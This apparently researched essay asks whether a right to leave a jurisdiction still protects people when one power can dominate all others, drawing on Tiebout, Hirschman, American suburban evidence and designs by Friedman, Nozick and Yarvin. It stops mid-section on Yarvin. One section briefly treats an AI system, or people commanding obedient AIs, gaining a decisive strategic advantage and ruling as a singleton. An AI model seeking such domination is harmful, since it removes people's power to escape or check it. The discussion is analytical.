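# Whether the right to leave still protects people when one power can dominate all others

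## What a right of exit protects and what it depends on

In political economy, exit means leaving a jurisdiction, or moving one's money or business out of it, in response to how its government behaves. A jurisdiction is any body that makes and enforces rules over people, such as a town, a state or a private city. Many thinkers have held that the freedom to leave protects people from bad government, because a ruler who taxes too heavily or serves people poorly will lose taxpayers. Competitive governance is an arrangement based on this idea, in which jurisdictions have to attract and keep residents who are free to leave.

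The idea that exit restrains rulers goes back at least to the eighteenth century. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1978) quoted a 1778 letter in which the French statesman Turgot predicted that America, by offering asylum to the oppressed, would force European governments to be "just and enlightened". Montesquieu had placed similar hopes in the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants send wealth abroad without leaving a trace. He thought rulers who could no longer seize that wealth would have to govern more wisely than they had intended. Both men assumed there would be somewhere to go that the ruler left behind could not reach. It is unclear how much protection remains when one state, company or AI system can outcompete, absorb or ignore every rival.

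### Towns as sellers, residents as shoppers

The modern theory began with a problem about public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. In the 1950s, the economists Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave had argued that no market could settle how much of these goods to provide, because sensible taxpayers would understate how much they wanted them in the hope that others would pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that for local services, people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. He compared a resident choosing a town to a shopper at a market, with local taxes as the prices.

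According to *The Tiebout Model at Fifty* (Fischel 2006), Charles Tiebout first suggested the idea as a graduate student in Musgrave's seminar, so jokingly that Musgrave was unsure whether he meant it. Later, when a colleague at Northwestern University complained about the cost of local services in Evanston, Illinois, Tiebout asked why he didn't just move. Despite the humour, Tiebout had a large ambition, to show that much of government could do without politics.

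Tiebout needed seven assumptions:

1. Residents can move freely, and they go to the town that best suits their fixed tastes.
2. They know how towns differ in taxes and services, and they act on what they know.
3. They have many towns to choose from.
4. Jobs tie nobody down. Everyone might as well be living on dividends.
5. No town's services help or harm people in other towns.
6. Every town has a best size, at which its services cost least per resident, because something in the town (land, say, or a beach) is in fixed supply.
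7. Towns below their best size try to attract people, towns above it try to shed them, and towns at it try to stay as they are.

For the question of protection, these come down to three requirements: mobility, many jurisdictions and no spillovers.

Mobility requires free movement, knowledge and independence from local jobs. It also requires a place that will let the mover in, and without one a right to leave is worth little. The full towns Tiebout describes hold their numbers steady through zoning laws and quiet agreements among estate agents, and the people they turn away must settle for the next best place.

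Tiebout's theory requires many jurisdictions, and it relies on limits to their growth to keep the number high. He imagined a town whose 13,000 residents need 500 yards of beach and have 600. If the population doubled, the town would be 400 yards short, so other people with the same tastes have to find or start a similar town. If a jurisdiction instead gets cheaper or better as it grows, nothing in the theory prevents one from ending up with everybody.

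A spillover is a benefit or harm that one jurisdiction's choices bring to people outside it. In Tiebout's examples, a town gains when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour polices badly. People cannot escape a spillover by choosing their own government well, because another government causes it. Where spillovers were serious, Tiebout suggested "some form of integration", such as state police or the FBI. But towns no longer compete on any function that passes to a higher level of government.

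It is worth being clear about how little of this concerns bad rulers. Tiebout's towns make no effort to please anyone. Each has its fixed pattern of taxes and services, and residents sort themselves among the patterns. The claim that competition also restrains greedy or lazy officials appears mainly in a footnote, where he remarked that a city manager whose taxes run above those of similar towns will soon be out of a job. Thomas Nechyba, writing in Ingram and Hong's *Land Policies and Their Outcomes* (2007), credited the fuller version to Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who in 1980 put forward the intuition that rivalry between local governments would weed out self-serving politicians much as markets weed out badly run firms. The protective case for exit rests on this second claim, which Tiebout barely argued. (Whether Americans really do choose homes with local government in mind is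 an empirical matter, and economists took it up in earnest only after 1969.)

### Exit beside voice

Tiebout's shopper never tries to change a government from inside, by voting, protest or complaint. Hirschman called such attempts "voice". In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he argued that economists, who were fond of competition, had neglected voice, while political scientists had neglected exit.

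Exit can weaken voice by removing the people most likely to use it. In the 1978 essay, Hirschman observed that the ships leaving Europe in the nineteenth century carried many of its actual or potential revolutionaries. He cited a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. But voting rights were spreading in many of the same countries, and Hirschman conjectured that emigration had helped, because with so many malcontents gone it was safer to give the vote to those who remained.

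He also thought that exit becomes a habit. In a society where people regularly end quarrels by walking away, they have little reason to develop other ways of settling them, and voice is likely to stay weak. If he was right, a population that has long relied on leaving will be badly prepared when leaving stops working.

Hirschman pointed out that income, wealth and, in the United States, race discrimination determine who can use a right of exit, and he blamed this inequality for part of the ruin of American inner cities. Money also moves more easily than people. Adam Smith had welcomed this as a check on oppressive taxation, noting that the owner of land is bound to the country where the land lies, while the owner of capital is "properly a citizen of the world". Hirschman argued that by the 1970s capital flight was just as often a way for the rich to veto taxes on their privileges. A government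 that fears exit responds most to those who can leave most easily, and they may not be the people who most need protection.

### Two further conditions

Hirschman's essay also includes a case that shows what Tiebout left out. In 1944, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described how families among the Nambikuara of central Brazil would leave for a better-run band if their chief was too exacting, kept too many women for himself or handled food shortages badly. Hirschman found similar habits among several peoples of central and southern Africa, and suggested that forest societies might come closer to the free-market economist's dream than modern suburbs do. These arrangements lasted a long time without the bands all merging into one, so he inferred that either bands that lost members could recover or bands above a certain size worked badly.

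The forest peoples still lost, because they were "no match" for societies that had arisen elsewhere with central political organisation and no exit. Competition between bands had kept chiefs in check, but it gave nobody the strength to resist a power that did not compete for members.

Tiebout did not have to face this problem because his towns were in the United States, where Evanston could not invade the next suburb or post guards to keep its taxpayers in. The towns had what may be called a guarantor, a higher power that keeps jurisdictions from attacking each other or holding residents by force. Without a guarantor, the right of exit also depends on no jurisdiction being able to take over the others or close their exits.

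The other unstated condition is that governments lose something when residents leave. Ireland in the 1950s is a good example. About 15 people per thousand emigrated each year between 1956 and 1961, politicians began to speak of a dying country, and in 1958 a national economic plan to develop Ireland and reduce emigration was accepted without opposition. Emigration fell considerably in the 1960s, although Hirschman left open whether the cause was the plan or a weakening British economy with fewer jobs to offer. East Germany suffered the same kind of loss and responded by building the Berlin Wall. Losing people gives a government a motive to act, but whether it improves itself or stops people from leaving depends on whether it can stop them.

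Some governments do not mind when people leave. Hirschman supposed that when a dispute drove someone out of a band, those who stayed probably thought "good riddance", and he noted that many authoritarian regimes deliberately deport their opponents. Even in Tiebout's model, overcrowded towns welcome departures. In such cases exit may still rescue the person who leaves, but it does not pressure the government to treat those who stay any better, and most arguments for competitive governance depend on that pressure.

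Put together, a right of exit protects people to the extent that five conditions hold:

1. People can move and be admitted.
2. There are many independent jurisdictions.
3. Spillovers are small.
4. No jurisdiction can take over the others or close their exits.
5. Governments lose something when residents leave.

### The most a government can take

How much protection does exit give when it works? A little algebra gives an answer. Let *b* be the yearly value to a resident of everything the government provides, and *t* what the government charges. Let *u* be the outside option: what the resident would have, after taxes, in the best place that would admit them. Let *m* be the moving cost, which includes everything the resident loses by moving (money, work, family ties, language), spread over the years that follow. Staying leaves the resident with *b* − *t*, and going leaves *u* − *m*. The resident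 therefore stays as long as

*b* − *t* ≥ *u* − *m*

and, rearranged, this puts a ceiling on the charge:

*t* ≤ *b* − *u* + *m*

The right-hand side is the extraction limit, the most a government can take from a resident before that resident gains by leaving. The charge could also include conscription or obedience, if one could put a monetary value on them.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a government spends 18 to provide services worth 30 to a resident. A rival that offered the same services at cost would leave the resident with 12, so *u* is 12. If moving costs the resident 4, the government can charge up to 30 − 12 + 4 = 22, which is 4 more than it spends. This overcharge equals the moving cost, and competition can't reduce it further.

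Now let one power absorb the rivals, so that *u* falls to 0. The ceiling rises to 34 and the overcharge to 16.

| Situation | Outside option *u* | Moving cost *m* | Most the government can charge | Overcharge above the cost of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals offer services at cost | 12 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Same rivals, moving is free | 12 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Rivals absorbed | 0 | 4 | 34 | 16 |
| Rivals absorbed, moving is free | 0 | 0 | 30 | 12 |
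| Leaving blocked | none | none | no limit from exit | no limit from exit |

At a charge of 34, the resident pays more than the services are worth but stays because leaving would cost 4 and gain nothing. The right to leave still exists, and moving is no harder than before. Making moving free would not help much either, because with the rivals gone the government could still take 12 above its costs, which is all the value it creates. If the government blocks leaving altogether, exit places no limit on the charge, and any remaining limit has to come from voice, revolt, the ruler's own restraint or the resident having nothing left to take.

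The sum ignores differences in people's moving costs. A government that can tell which residents would find it harder to leave will charge them more. The sum also ignores land, which cannot move. In 1981, Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz showed that officials can keep overcharging even when many towns compete, as Nechyba's chapter in Ingram and Hong reports. Suppose a town raises its taxes and wastes the money. Some residents want to leave, but they must first sell their houses, and buyers who foresee the higher taxes offer less. Once prices have dropped far enough, living there is as good a bargain as living elsewhere, so the town stays full. The owners have paid for the waste and cannot recover their loss by leaving. More competition reduces how much officials can overcharge, but it does not end overcharging while the supply of land stays fixed. The extraction limit is best read as a limit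 on what a government can take from things that can leave.

### When one agent can dominate the rest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in 2014 for a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". The lead required depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a dominant agent might have to withstand every present and future attack.

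The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might never use it. If it did, the result could be what *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Such an agency might rule well. It might even guarantee people's right to move between thousands of towns under its rule. But residents who left a town would still be under the agency's rule, and their right to move would last only as long as the agency chose.

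The dominant power could be a state, a bloc of allies, a company, a few people who command AI systems, or an AI system acting on its own. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, is mainly about countries, but it also considers a small group that seizes power and has obedient AIs run the government and much of the economy. It describes a single company as less likely than a country to outgrow the world, "but strikingly plausible". What matters to a resident is whether the dominant power makes and enforces rules, and whether anywhere is beyond its reach.

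A dominant agent could defeat exit by outcompeting its rivals, by absorbing them, or by ceasing to need residents.

Forethought points out that a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage simply by outgrowing all the others, without aggression and without breaking any international norm. (RAND, an American research institute, uses the term decisive economic advantage for a self-reinforcing lead that grows until rivals can no longer restore the balance.) In the example above, suppose the leading jurisdiction's services become worth 60 instead of 30, at the same cost of 18, while its rivals still offer 12. The most it can charge rises from 22 to 52. A resident who pays that still keeps 8, so the government can take the entire gain. People may flock to such a place, with good reason, even as their power to bargain with it shrinks.

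Absorption directly worsens the resident's outside option. The dominant agent may conquer its rivals, buy them or merge with them, or it may let them survive but press them to turn newcomers away. In each case *u* falls, and the resident moves down the table towards an overcharge of 16.

An agent that no longer needs residents can leave its rivals alone. They may be numerous, well run and willing to take people in, so that anyone who is badly treated can still escape to them. The extraction limit is still the point at which a resident would do better to leave. But the agent has no reason to stay below it, because it gets its income, labour and soldiers elsewhere and loses nothing when residents leave.

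## American local governments and the evidence that exit works

The suburbs of a large American city come close to meeting Tiebout's assumptions, so exit should protect people there if it does anywhere. A household can often choose among dozens or hundreds of towns without changing jobs. Moving a few miles is fairly cheap, and the national government acts as the towns' guarantor.

### What house prices show

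If people choose towns partly for their taxes and services, houses should be cheaper in a town that charges a lot and delivers little. The economist Wallace Oates was the first to test this systematically, in *The Effects of Property Taxes and Local Public Spending on Property Values* (1969). He compared 53 residential towns in the New Jersey part of the New York metropolitan region, each with between 10,000 and 50,000 people, using the median value of owner-occupied houses, the effective property tax rate and school spending per pupil. He adjusted for distance from Manhattan, the size and age of the houses, and residents' incomes. House values can also affect tax rates, since a town full of expensive houses can raise the same money at a lower rate. Oates therefore used a two-stage method, in which he predicted tax rates and school spending from other facts about the towns and then used the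 predictions in place of the actual figures.

Oates estimated that raising the tax rate from 2% to 3%, with no change in services, would reduce the price of a $20,000 house by about $1,500. That was roughly two-thirds of the $2,260 fall that would be expected if buyers took full account of the extra tax over a forty-year life of the house, at 5% interest. Raising school spending from $350 to $450 a pupil added about $1,200 to the price. House prices would therefore have stayed about the same in a town that raised taxes and spent the money on its schools, but fallen in a town that wasted it. Oates warned that the figures were only orders of magnitude. A comparison of 53 towns at one date also can't fully separate the effect of taxes from the effect of who had chosen to live where.

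### Do people actually move?

Oates had data on prices but not on people moving. In *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, Banzhaf and Walsh (2008) studied movement directly, using air pollution. They laid a grid over California's urban areas and drew a circle half a mile across around each point, which gave them 25,166 small neighbourhoods. They used a federal register of sites that release toxic chemicals to identify neighbourhoods with polluters nearby around 1990 and around 2000. About one in ten had them at the start. Over the decade, 4% of neighbourhoods lost all their polluters and 1% gained some for the first time. To avoid mistaking a local slump for a reaction to dirty air, they ran versions of the test that compared neighbourhoods within the same school district or zip code.

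Neighbourhoods that already had polluters in 1990 lost 10% to 16% of their population relative to the others. The arrival of a polluter reduced a clean neighbourhood's population by 5% to 9%, and the departure of a neighbourhood's last polluter increased it by 5% to 7%. These figures give an almost empty neighbourhood the same weight as a crowded one. When Banzhaf and Walsh weighted neighbourhoods by population, the loss from existing pollution shrank to roughly 3% to 5% and the gain from the last polluter's departure to about 3%, while the effect of a new polluter was statistically indistinguishable from zero in most of their tests.

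Average incomes also grew by $2,000 or $3,000 less in the polluted neighbourhoods than in similar clean ones, though this result was weaker after weighting. De Silva (2024) compared counties in *Tiebout Sorting and Toxic Releases* and found that the households moving to cleaner places were relatively rich, which fits Hirschman's complaint about who gets to use exit.

This is good evidence that people move in response to local conditions, but weaker evidence that they hold governments to account. The pollution came from factories, and two neighbourhoods in the same zip code often have the same local government, so a family could move a mile to escape the fumes and still have the same mayor.

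How much people know is also uncertain. Fischel describes a survey of parents in Washington, DC, by Jack Buckley and Mark Schneider, in which those who had recently picked a charter school (publicly funded but independently run) had more mistaken beliefs about its quality than those who had not picked one. He answers that house prices track the differences between school districts fairly accurately, so somebody must know about them. That seems right, though a minority of careful buyers could be enough to set the price.

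### Land cannot leave

Matthew Edel and Elliott Sclar pointed out a problem with Oates's result in 1974. In Tiebout's model, house prices should not reflect local taxes and schools at all. If buyers will pay extra to live in a well-run town, people should keep setting up similar towns until the premium disappears. A lasting premium means that new towns are not appearing. Epple and Nechyba accept this point in their survey, *Fiscal Decentralization*. The price differences show that people do shop among towns, but that this puts too little pressure on the towns to make them fully efficient.

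Epple and Zelenitz concluded in 1981 that Tiebout competition, in which residents choose among local governments by moving, does not remove the need for politics. Officials can still overcharge because land cannot move, and a worked example shows how much they can take from landowners.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that moving is free and that identical houses in identical towns sell for $300,000, of which $200,000 is the cost of the building and $100,000 the value of the land. The officials of one town raise the tax on each house by $2,000 a year and spend the money on themselves. Some residents try to sell, and prices fall. At 5% interest, a $40,000 discount makes up for the tax, because $40,000 in the bank would earn a buyer $2,000 a year. Once the price falls to $260,000, people stop leaving, and the officials still collect the extra $2,000 a year from every house.

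Anyone who owned a house there when the tax went up can stay and pay $2,000 a year, or sell and lose $40,000, which is an equivalent loss. In terms of the extraction limit, the overcharge creates its own moving cost, and the two rise together until the land is worth nothing, at an extra tax of $5,000 a year in the example. Beyond that, a house sells for less than it costs to build, so builders stop building, owners let houses run down, and the town shrinks. Tenants do better than owners because rents fall along with prices and the landlord bears the loss.

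The economist David Friedman gave a short version of the argument in a comment on *Absurdities of the Tiebout Model*, a Bet On It post by the economist Bryan Caplan. Friedman added that clever rulers would provide an efficient set of services, then tax away the value of the land and keep the revenue. Caplan (2001), in *Standing Tiebout on His Head*, had already published a model of this kind, in which owners cannot escape even though moving costs nothing. The problem does not depend on the property tax, since Powell (2004), in *Competition and Monopoly Power in Local Government*, showed that most taxes on property owners allow some overcharging.

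Property values offer some evidence that exit works. *On the Political Economy of Land Value Capitalization* reports lower property values in cities that pay their public workers significantly more than similar public workers earn elsewhere. If the extra pay buys no better service, landowners bear the cost through those lower values.

### Why a town would bother to compete

Because of land, officials can get away with overcharging, but Caplan thinks the deeper trouble is that they gain so little from doing well. On his blog, Bet On It, he notes that a business owner who finds a cheaper way to make something keeps the savings, while a mayor who provides the same services for lower taxes keeps none. He thinks officials therefore don't try very hard, even when many towns compete.

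Caplan's main example is schools. Property taxes, which childless households and businesses also pay, cover much of their cost. He argues that if towns had to compete for taxpayers, childless people would move to towns with no schools and very low taxes, and businesses would settle just outside the nearest residential town. This objection is weaker than it looks for childless homeowners because, on Oates's figures, good schools raise the price of every house, so these owners can recover some of the school tax by eventually selling to a family. It is harder to explain why businesses stay.

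Fischel answers the general objection by arguing that even if the mayor does not keep the savings, the homeowners who elect the mayor do. For most Americans a house is their main form of saving, and its price depends on how well the town is run. Owners therefore have a reason to watch local officials, much as shareholders watch a company's managers. Falling prices trap owners in a badly run town, but the risk of such a fall also makes them pay attention beforehand. Epple and Nechyba cite a 1994 proof by Suzanne Scotchmer that if local governments try to maximise the value of land, the result is as efficient as existing town boundaries allow.

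Caplan anticipated this reply. If good local government depends on elections, he says, Tiebout's claim that competition can replace politics has already failed, and all the familiar faults of elections return. He argues in *Tiebout Was Wrong… but Why?* that the chance of one vote deciding the outcome is tiny even in a small town, so voters have little reason to inform themselves. They may also punish good management. He expects that a mayor who tried to replace overpaid school gym coaches would lose office. In an exchange with Caplan on Bet On It, Hatfield, who defends Tiebout, answered that the fair comparison is with state and national governments, and that local ones do better.

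Fischel's account seems most convincing for small suburbs. In the volume Fischel edited, William Hoyt argues that developers or entrenched bureaucrats can capture a large city more easily than a small one, and that house prices in large cities reflect taxes and services less fully. Hoyt's evidence is not conclusive, but his theory would explain why Tiebout's model performs better in empirical tests of suburbs than of central cities.

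Homeowners have not always trusted local elections. Voters in a growing number of states capped local taxes, beginning with California in 1978. In Massachusetts the cap was 2.5% of a property's value. Bradbury and colleagues (2001) say that in most cases the support came from people who feared that officials would tax them for services worth less than they cost. Voters who were confident that they could discipline a town by leaving it, or by voting out its council, would have had little need for such a law.

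Even if Fischel is right, the homeowner's protection comes from a vote. The possibility that buyers will go elsewhere puts the owner's savings at risk, which gives the owner a reason to use the vote well. Without the vote, the price of the house can fall and officials don't have to respond.

### Who gets in

Homeowners who vote to protect the value of their houses also vote on who may build nearby, through zoning. More than 25,000 American local governments have zoning power, which lets them decide what people may build and where. A town may not bar people from moving in, but it can forbid apartment buildings or require an acre of land for every house.

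Towns have a financial reason to be selective about who moves in, because households pay property tax according to the value of their homes, but all households in the same town get the same schools. *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization* (Calabrese, Epple and Romano, 2011) models the effects in a metropolitan area with realistic incomes, divided into a city and four suburbs, where households choose where to live and vote on the local property tax. It compares the result with the same area under a single government that sets one tax rate and provides the same services everywhere.

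In the model, dividing the area into towns made 63% of residents worse off, with an average loss of $51. Under an efficient arrangement, with households in the right towns and each paying its town a flat charge (a "head tax") for services, the average gain would have been $1,459, or 2.67% of average income. Property taxes prevented this because poorer households crowded into rich suburbs, where they bought small houses, paid little tax and used the expensive schools. The richest suburb held 16% of the population, compared with 3% in the efficient arrangement. To check this explanation, Calabrese and colleagues kept the property taxes but placed every household in the town where it would live under the efficient arrangement. This produced 81% of the possible gain.

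More competition did not help, since even with as many as 100 towns the average loss changed by less than $2. The ease of building mattered much more. When it was very hard to add houses, prices in the rich suburbs rose so fast that they kept most newcomers out, and dividing the area produced an average gain of about $400.

The model leaves out any pressure that competition might put on wasteful officials, so it tests how well people sort themselves among towns and provides little evidence about whether exit restrains a bad government. "Efficient" here means that total gains exceed total losses. Under the efficient arrangement, 74% of households would be worse off than under a single government, mainly because poorer households could no longer use services that richer ones had paid for.

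In 1975 Bruce Hamilton proposed zoning as the cure for crowding. If a town sets a minimum standard for houses, nobody can buy a cheap one, everybody pays roughly the same tax, and the property tax works as an entry fee. Researchers disagree about whether real zoning does this. Calabrese and colleagues doubt it, because actual towns contain a wide mix of incomes and plot sizes. Banzhaf (2014), in *The Market for Local Public Goods*, defends the market analogy and reads the evidence as showing that zoning has been enough to put a price on entry.

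Effective zoning hurts people outside the town. A family that cannot afford the smallest house the good suburbs allow must choose among the places that remain, and its present town needs only to be better than those to keep it. The courts do not let towns zone by race, religion or income, but Fischel suspects that objections to a new apartment building are often less about light and air than about the poorer people who might live in it. Suburban officials have learned to talk about "small-town character" instead. Caplan cites research suggesting that housing regulation has pushed American house prices to roughly double the cost of production, including land. He sees this as further evidence against Tiebout, because a town with enough close rivals could not raise its prices by restricting building.

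### Competition by permission

State governments can override local zoning whenever they like. Fischel uses another model by Calabrese, Epple and Romano to suggest one reason they hold back. The people rich suburbs keep out are usually better off than the average city resident, so the city gains from having them and has little reason to ask its state legislators to intervene.

A state can also end most of the competition between its towns. In December 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that school districts must equalise their spending. Eighteen months later, the state's voters halved the property tax and tightly limited future increases. Until then, a Californian family that disliked its town's combination of school spending and taxes could move to a town with a different one. Afterwards towns differed much less in what they offered, although families still cared a good deal about which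 school district they lived in, and test scores remained as unequal as before. The towns could influence these changes only through their residents' votes.

American towns therefore compete under a guarantor that none of them could defeat and that can change the terms of competition or end it. Someone who moves from Evanston to the next suburb gets a new town council but keeps the same state and federal governments. Exit gives residents real choices and, through house prices, some influence. But no suburb has ever been able to conquer the others, so the American evidence cannot show whether exit would survive if one could. Oates warned against applying Tiebout's conclusions to countries, where people have fewer places to choose from and stronger ties to the place they would leave.

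## Three designs for a world of competing governments, and who restrains the strongest

Three writers have designed worlds in which governments would compete for residents much as American towns do. These governments would not start out under anything like the American federal government, so each writer had to explain what would stop the strongest from taking over the rest. David Friedman relied mainly on the cost of war, the programmer Curtis Yarvin on the desire of each government's owners for profit, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander on a central army.

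### Protection for hire

Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, first published in 1973, replaces territorial governments with private agencies that sell protection. People can change agencies without moving house, so leaving one is very easy.

Friedman argues that the agencies would avoid fighting because it would be expensive. In his example, someone steals his television, and his agency, Tannahelp, has a photograph of the thief, who is a customer of another agency, Dawn Defense. Tannahelp could send six men to collect the set, and Dawn could send eight to stop them. If they fought, both firms would have to pay their men more for the risk and charge their customers more, and a third firm would then undercut them. So the two agencies take the case to an arbitrator, and in time they agree on arbitrators in advance.

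A simple inequality captures the argument. Let *V* be the value of the disputes between two agencies, *p* one agency's chance of winning if they fight, *c* its cost of fighting, and *a* the share that an arbitrator would award it. That agency does at least as well by arbitrating as long as

*aV* ≥ *pV* − *c*, or *c* ≥ (*p* − *a*)*V*

If the agencies are equally strong and the arbitrator is even-handed, *p* and *a* are both one half, and any cost of fighting makes arbitration the better choice. If instead *V* is 100 and one agency wins nine fights in ten at a cost of 5, fighting is worth 85 to that agency and even-handed arbitration only 50, so it will arbitrate only if it gets at least 85% of what is in dispute. Agencies may still arbitrate when their strength is very unequal, but the weaker one's customers will get little. Friedman's step from "war is expensive" to "disputes will be settled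 fairly" therefore assumes roughly equal strength.

He also argues that customers will desert an agency that fights, however many battles it wins, because it charges more and brings the fighting to their front yards. He imagines a world where moving between countries costs nothing and everyone speaks the same language. If a president of France announced conscription and new military taxes, he would wake up to find only himself, three generals and twenty-seven war correspondents left in the country. The example depends on the president needing those people to pay taxes and serve, and on their having somewhere to go that he cannot reach. An agency's customers likewise need a rival that can protect them from the agency they are leaving.

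Friedman saw that this depends on how many agencies there are. He thought that two or three agencies covering the whole United States might successfully conspire to become a government, but that if there were 10,000, customers would hire some of them for protection against the rest. He guessed that the number would be nearer 10,000 than 3, because the record of existing police forces suggests that an agency with a million customers would be far too big to be efficient.

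But the best size for a police force may be much smaller than the best size for an army. Friedman wrote in a 2005 comment on Econlib, an economics website, that economies of scale probably continue to larger sizes in fighting than in enforcing rights. If so, each of the 10,000 efficient agencies could be helpless against a single army. In his book, he calls national defence "the hard problem" for the same reason. An invader could threaten to destroy any community that refused to pay tribute, and prove the threat with one nuclear weapon. A defence large enough to prevent this would protect people whether or not they paid for it, which makes it hard to sell. Friedman estimated that a minimal defence was worth about ten times its cost, but he found no sure way to finance it without taxes.

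In a later post, *My Response to David Osterfeld*, Friedman pointed out that defenders only have to make an attack unprofitable, not impossible. His example is the Estonian Defence League, whose 16,000 volunteers train as insurgents for sport. Estonia has 1.3 million people and an army of 6,000. Volunteers like these are his best answer to unequal strength, because they raise *c* for an attacker who would easily win the opening battle. They help less against an attacker content to destroy what it cannot occupy. Estonia also belongs to NATO, so its survival can't show that the volunteers would be enough on their own.

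### One agency in each territory

The philosopher Robert Nozick began with similar agencies and ended with something close to a state. In Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), two agencies reach opposite verdicts on the same case and each tries to enforce its own. He thought only three outcomes worth considering:

1. One agency always wins, and the loser's customers go over to it.
2. Each agency wins near its own headquarters, and people move or switch until each agency has a territory to itself.
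3. The agencies are evenly matched, and to avoid endless fighting they set up a common court of appeal.

In all three cases, almost everyone in an area ends up under a single system that judges disputes and enforces the verdicts.

Equal strength matters only to the third outcome, the only one in which people in the same area can still choose between agencies. When one agency always wins, customers create the monopoly by leaving the losing agencies. Nozick argues that this happens because the value of protection depends on how strong everyone else is. Unlike a second-best car, which still gets its owner to work, a second-best protector loses value with every customer who joins the best one. The winning agency therefore gains customers whether or not it treats them well, whereas in Tiebout's theory and its successors, people who leave choose the place that serves them best.

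A critic writing for the Mises Institute, a libertarian research centre, objected that most of these outcomes involve agencies fighting battles, which contradicts Nozick's own assumptions about them. I doubt this objection shows that the smaller agencies would survive, since customers who can see which agency would win a battle have the same reason to switch to it even if no battle takes place.

 

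A later article from the Mises Institute notes that other critics have doubted the third outcome, and it does seem a stretch to count several firms as one state because they share a court of appeal.

Nozick also considered an agency that openly robs people. Other agencies might unite against it, and it would have a harder time than a state because its victims would feel no duty to obey it, pay it or fight for it. Their unwillingness restrains the agency only while it needs their cooperation.

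### Cooperation and cartels

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that protection agencies could become a government by acting together, even if they were evenly matched. That arrangement looks safest for customers because no agency can dominate the others. Cowen set out the steps again in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (1994). Unlike a supermarket, which can keep its customers during a price war, a protection agency can't attract customers if its rivals ignore its decisions. Each agency therefore has to belong to a network that settles disputes. The network must be able to punish members that defy its rulings, such as a firm that promises never to hand over guilty customers. It could use the same power to punish a firm for charging too little. The members could then divide the country into exclusive territories and levy taxes, and no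 newcomer could undercut them, because nobody would honour its decisions.

Friedman's large number of agencies did not reassure Cowen, who pointed out that the United States has a great many police forces and they still work together. He argued that the important number is how many independent bodies can give a final ruling. Agencies too scattered to collude would also be too scattered to punish renegades. Small groups of colluding agencies would be small governments, which he expected to merge over time.

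Cowen's cartel works only if each member is weaker than the others combined. Roughly equal strength helps meet that condition, so the equality that protects customers in Friedman's account doesn't protect them here. If one agency is stronger than all the others combined, they cannot discipline it, and its monopoly replaces the cartel.

Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, replied that Cowen had failed to distinguish two kinds of cooperation. Some cooperation enforces itself. Drivers keep to the same side of the road, for example, because anyone who doesn't will crash. They put arbitration in this group. Price-fixing doesn't enforce itself. If every other agency charges 30 for protection that costs 18 to provide, an agency that charges 25 will take their customers and still make a profit. A cartel therefore needs a way to punish cheats, but an arbitration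 network may not need one. Caplan had earlier argued that agencies need only make agreements in pairs, in which case there might be no network to capture.

Cowen and Sutter conceded in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy* that collusion is harder than arbitration. But they argued that arbitration takes much more organisation than agreeing on which side of the road to drive, and that a network capable of arbitration can keep newcomers out by refusing to arbitrate with them.

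Whether that boycott would hold depends on the newcomer's strength. An agency that refuses to arbitrate has to be ready to fight, so members can ignore a small newcomer at little risk, but a strong one makes refusal dangerous and tempts them to abandon the boycott. Caplan and Stringham's argument also relies on roughly equal strength at an earlier step, because arbitration enforces itself only if every agency would lose by fighting. An agency that wins nine fights in ten has no such reason to accept even-handed rulings.

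### If the strong will rule anyway

The economist Randall Holcombe thought this debate missed the practical problem. In "Government: Unnecessary but Inevitable" (2004), he agreed with the anarchists that people could do without government, but argued that the strong would impose one on them anyway. He advised people to create their own government first, because it might be less predatory than one forced on them by outsiders. Block quotes this advice in *Governmental Inevitability* in order to reject it.

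Leeson and Stringham (2005), in *Is Government Inevitable?*, replied to the argument's author that if the strong always get their way, they will also do so inside a limited government, and it won't stay limited. If something can restrain them there, it might restrain them without a government too. Leeson and Stringham also pointed out that countries have no government above them and show few signs of acquiring one.

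Holcombe assumes unequal strength from the start. The example of the international system, by contrast, depends on a degree of balance, because no state has yet been able to defeat all the others together. Still, the example has some force even where strength is unequal, since many small countries survive beside neighbours that could easily overrun them. In his reply, Holcombe welcomed the challenge, arguing that government becomes weaker as more people question whether it is inevitable. But he agreed that anarchy would need a shift in ideology, which he thought was a long way off.

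### Patchwork and the locked gun

Friedman believed that ultimately only an armed population willing to fight could stop protection agencies from becoming a government. Curtis Yarvin's design deliberately removes that safeguard. Yarvin published the design in blog posts under the name Mencius Moldbug, and a lightly edited compilation appeared as *Patchwork* (2008).

Patchwork would replace today's countries with tens or hundreds of thousands of small sovereign ones, which Moldbug called realms. Shareholders would own each realm, appoint someone to run it and expect a profit. Residents would have no vote but would be free to leave, and a realm that treated them badly would lose customers and land value. In *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit*, Smith and Burrows (2021) place the idea in a wider movement that imagines nation-states splitting into "gov-corps".

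An owner who rules without popular support has to worry about the army. In a discussion on Econlib (2009), the commenter Devin Finbarr objected that one general might overthrow another to "put his own mouth to the hose of state revenues". Finbarr thought the present system, whatever its faults, prevented this well, because soldiers stick to an arrangement when they expect everyone else to. Moldbug answered that "technology obviates loyalty". Under what he called a cryptographic command chain, weapons would fire only with a code that came ultimately from the shareholders. A rebel general would have nothing to offer his followers, because their guns would not work.

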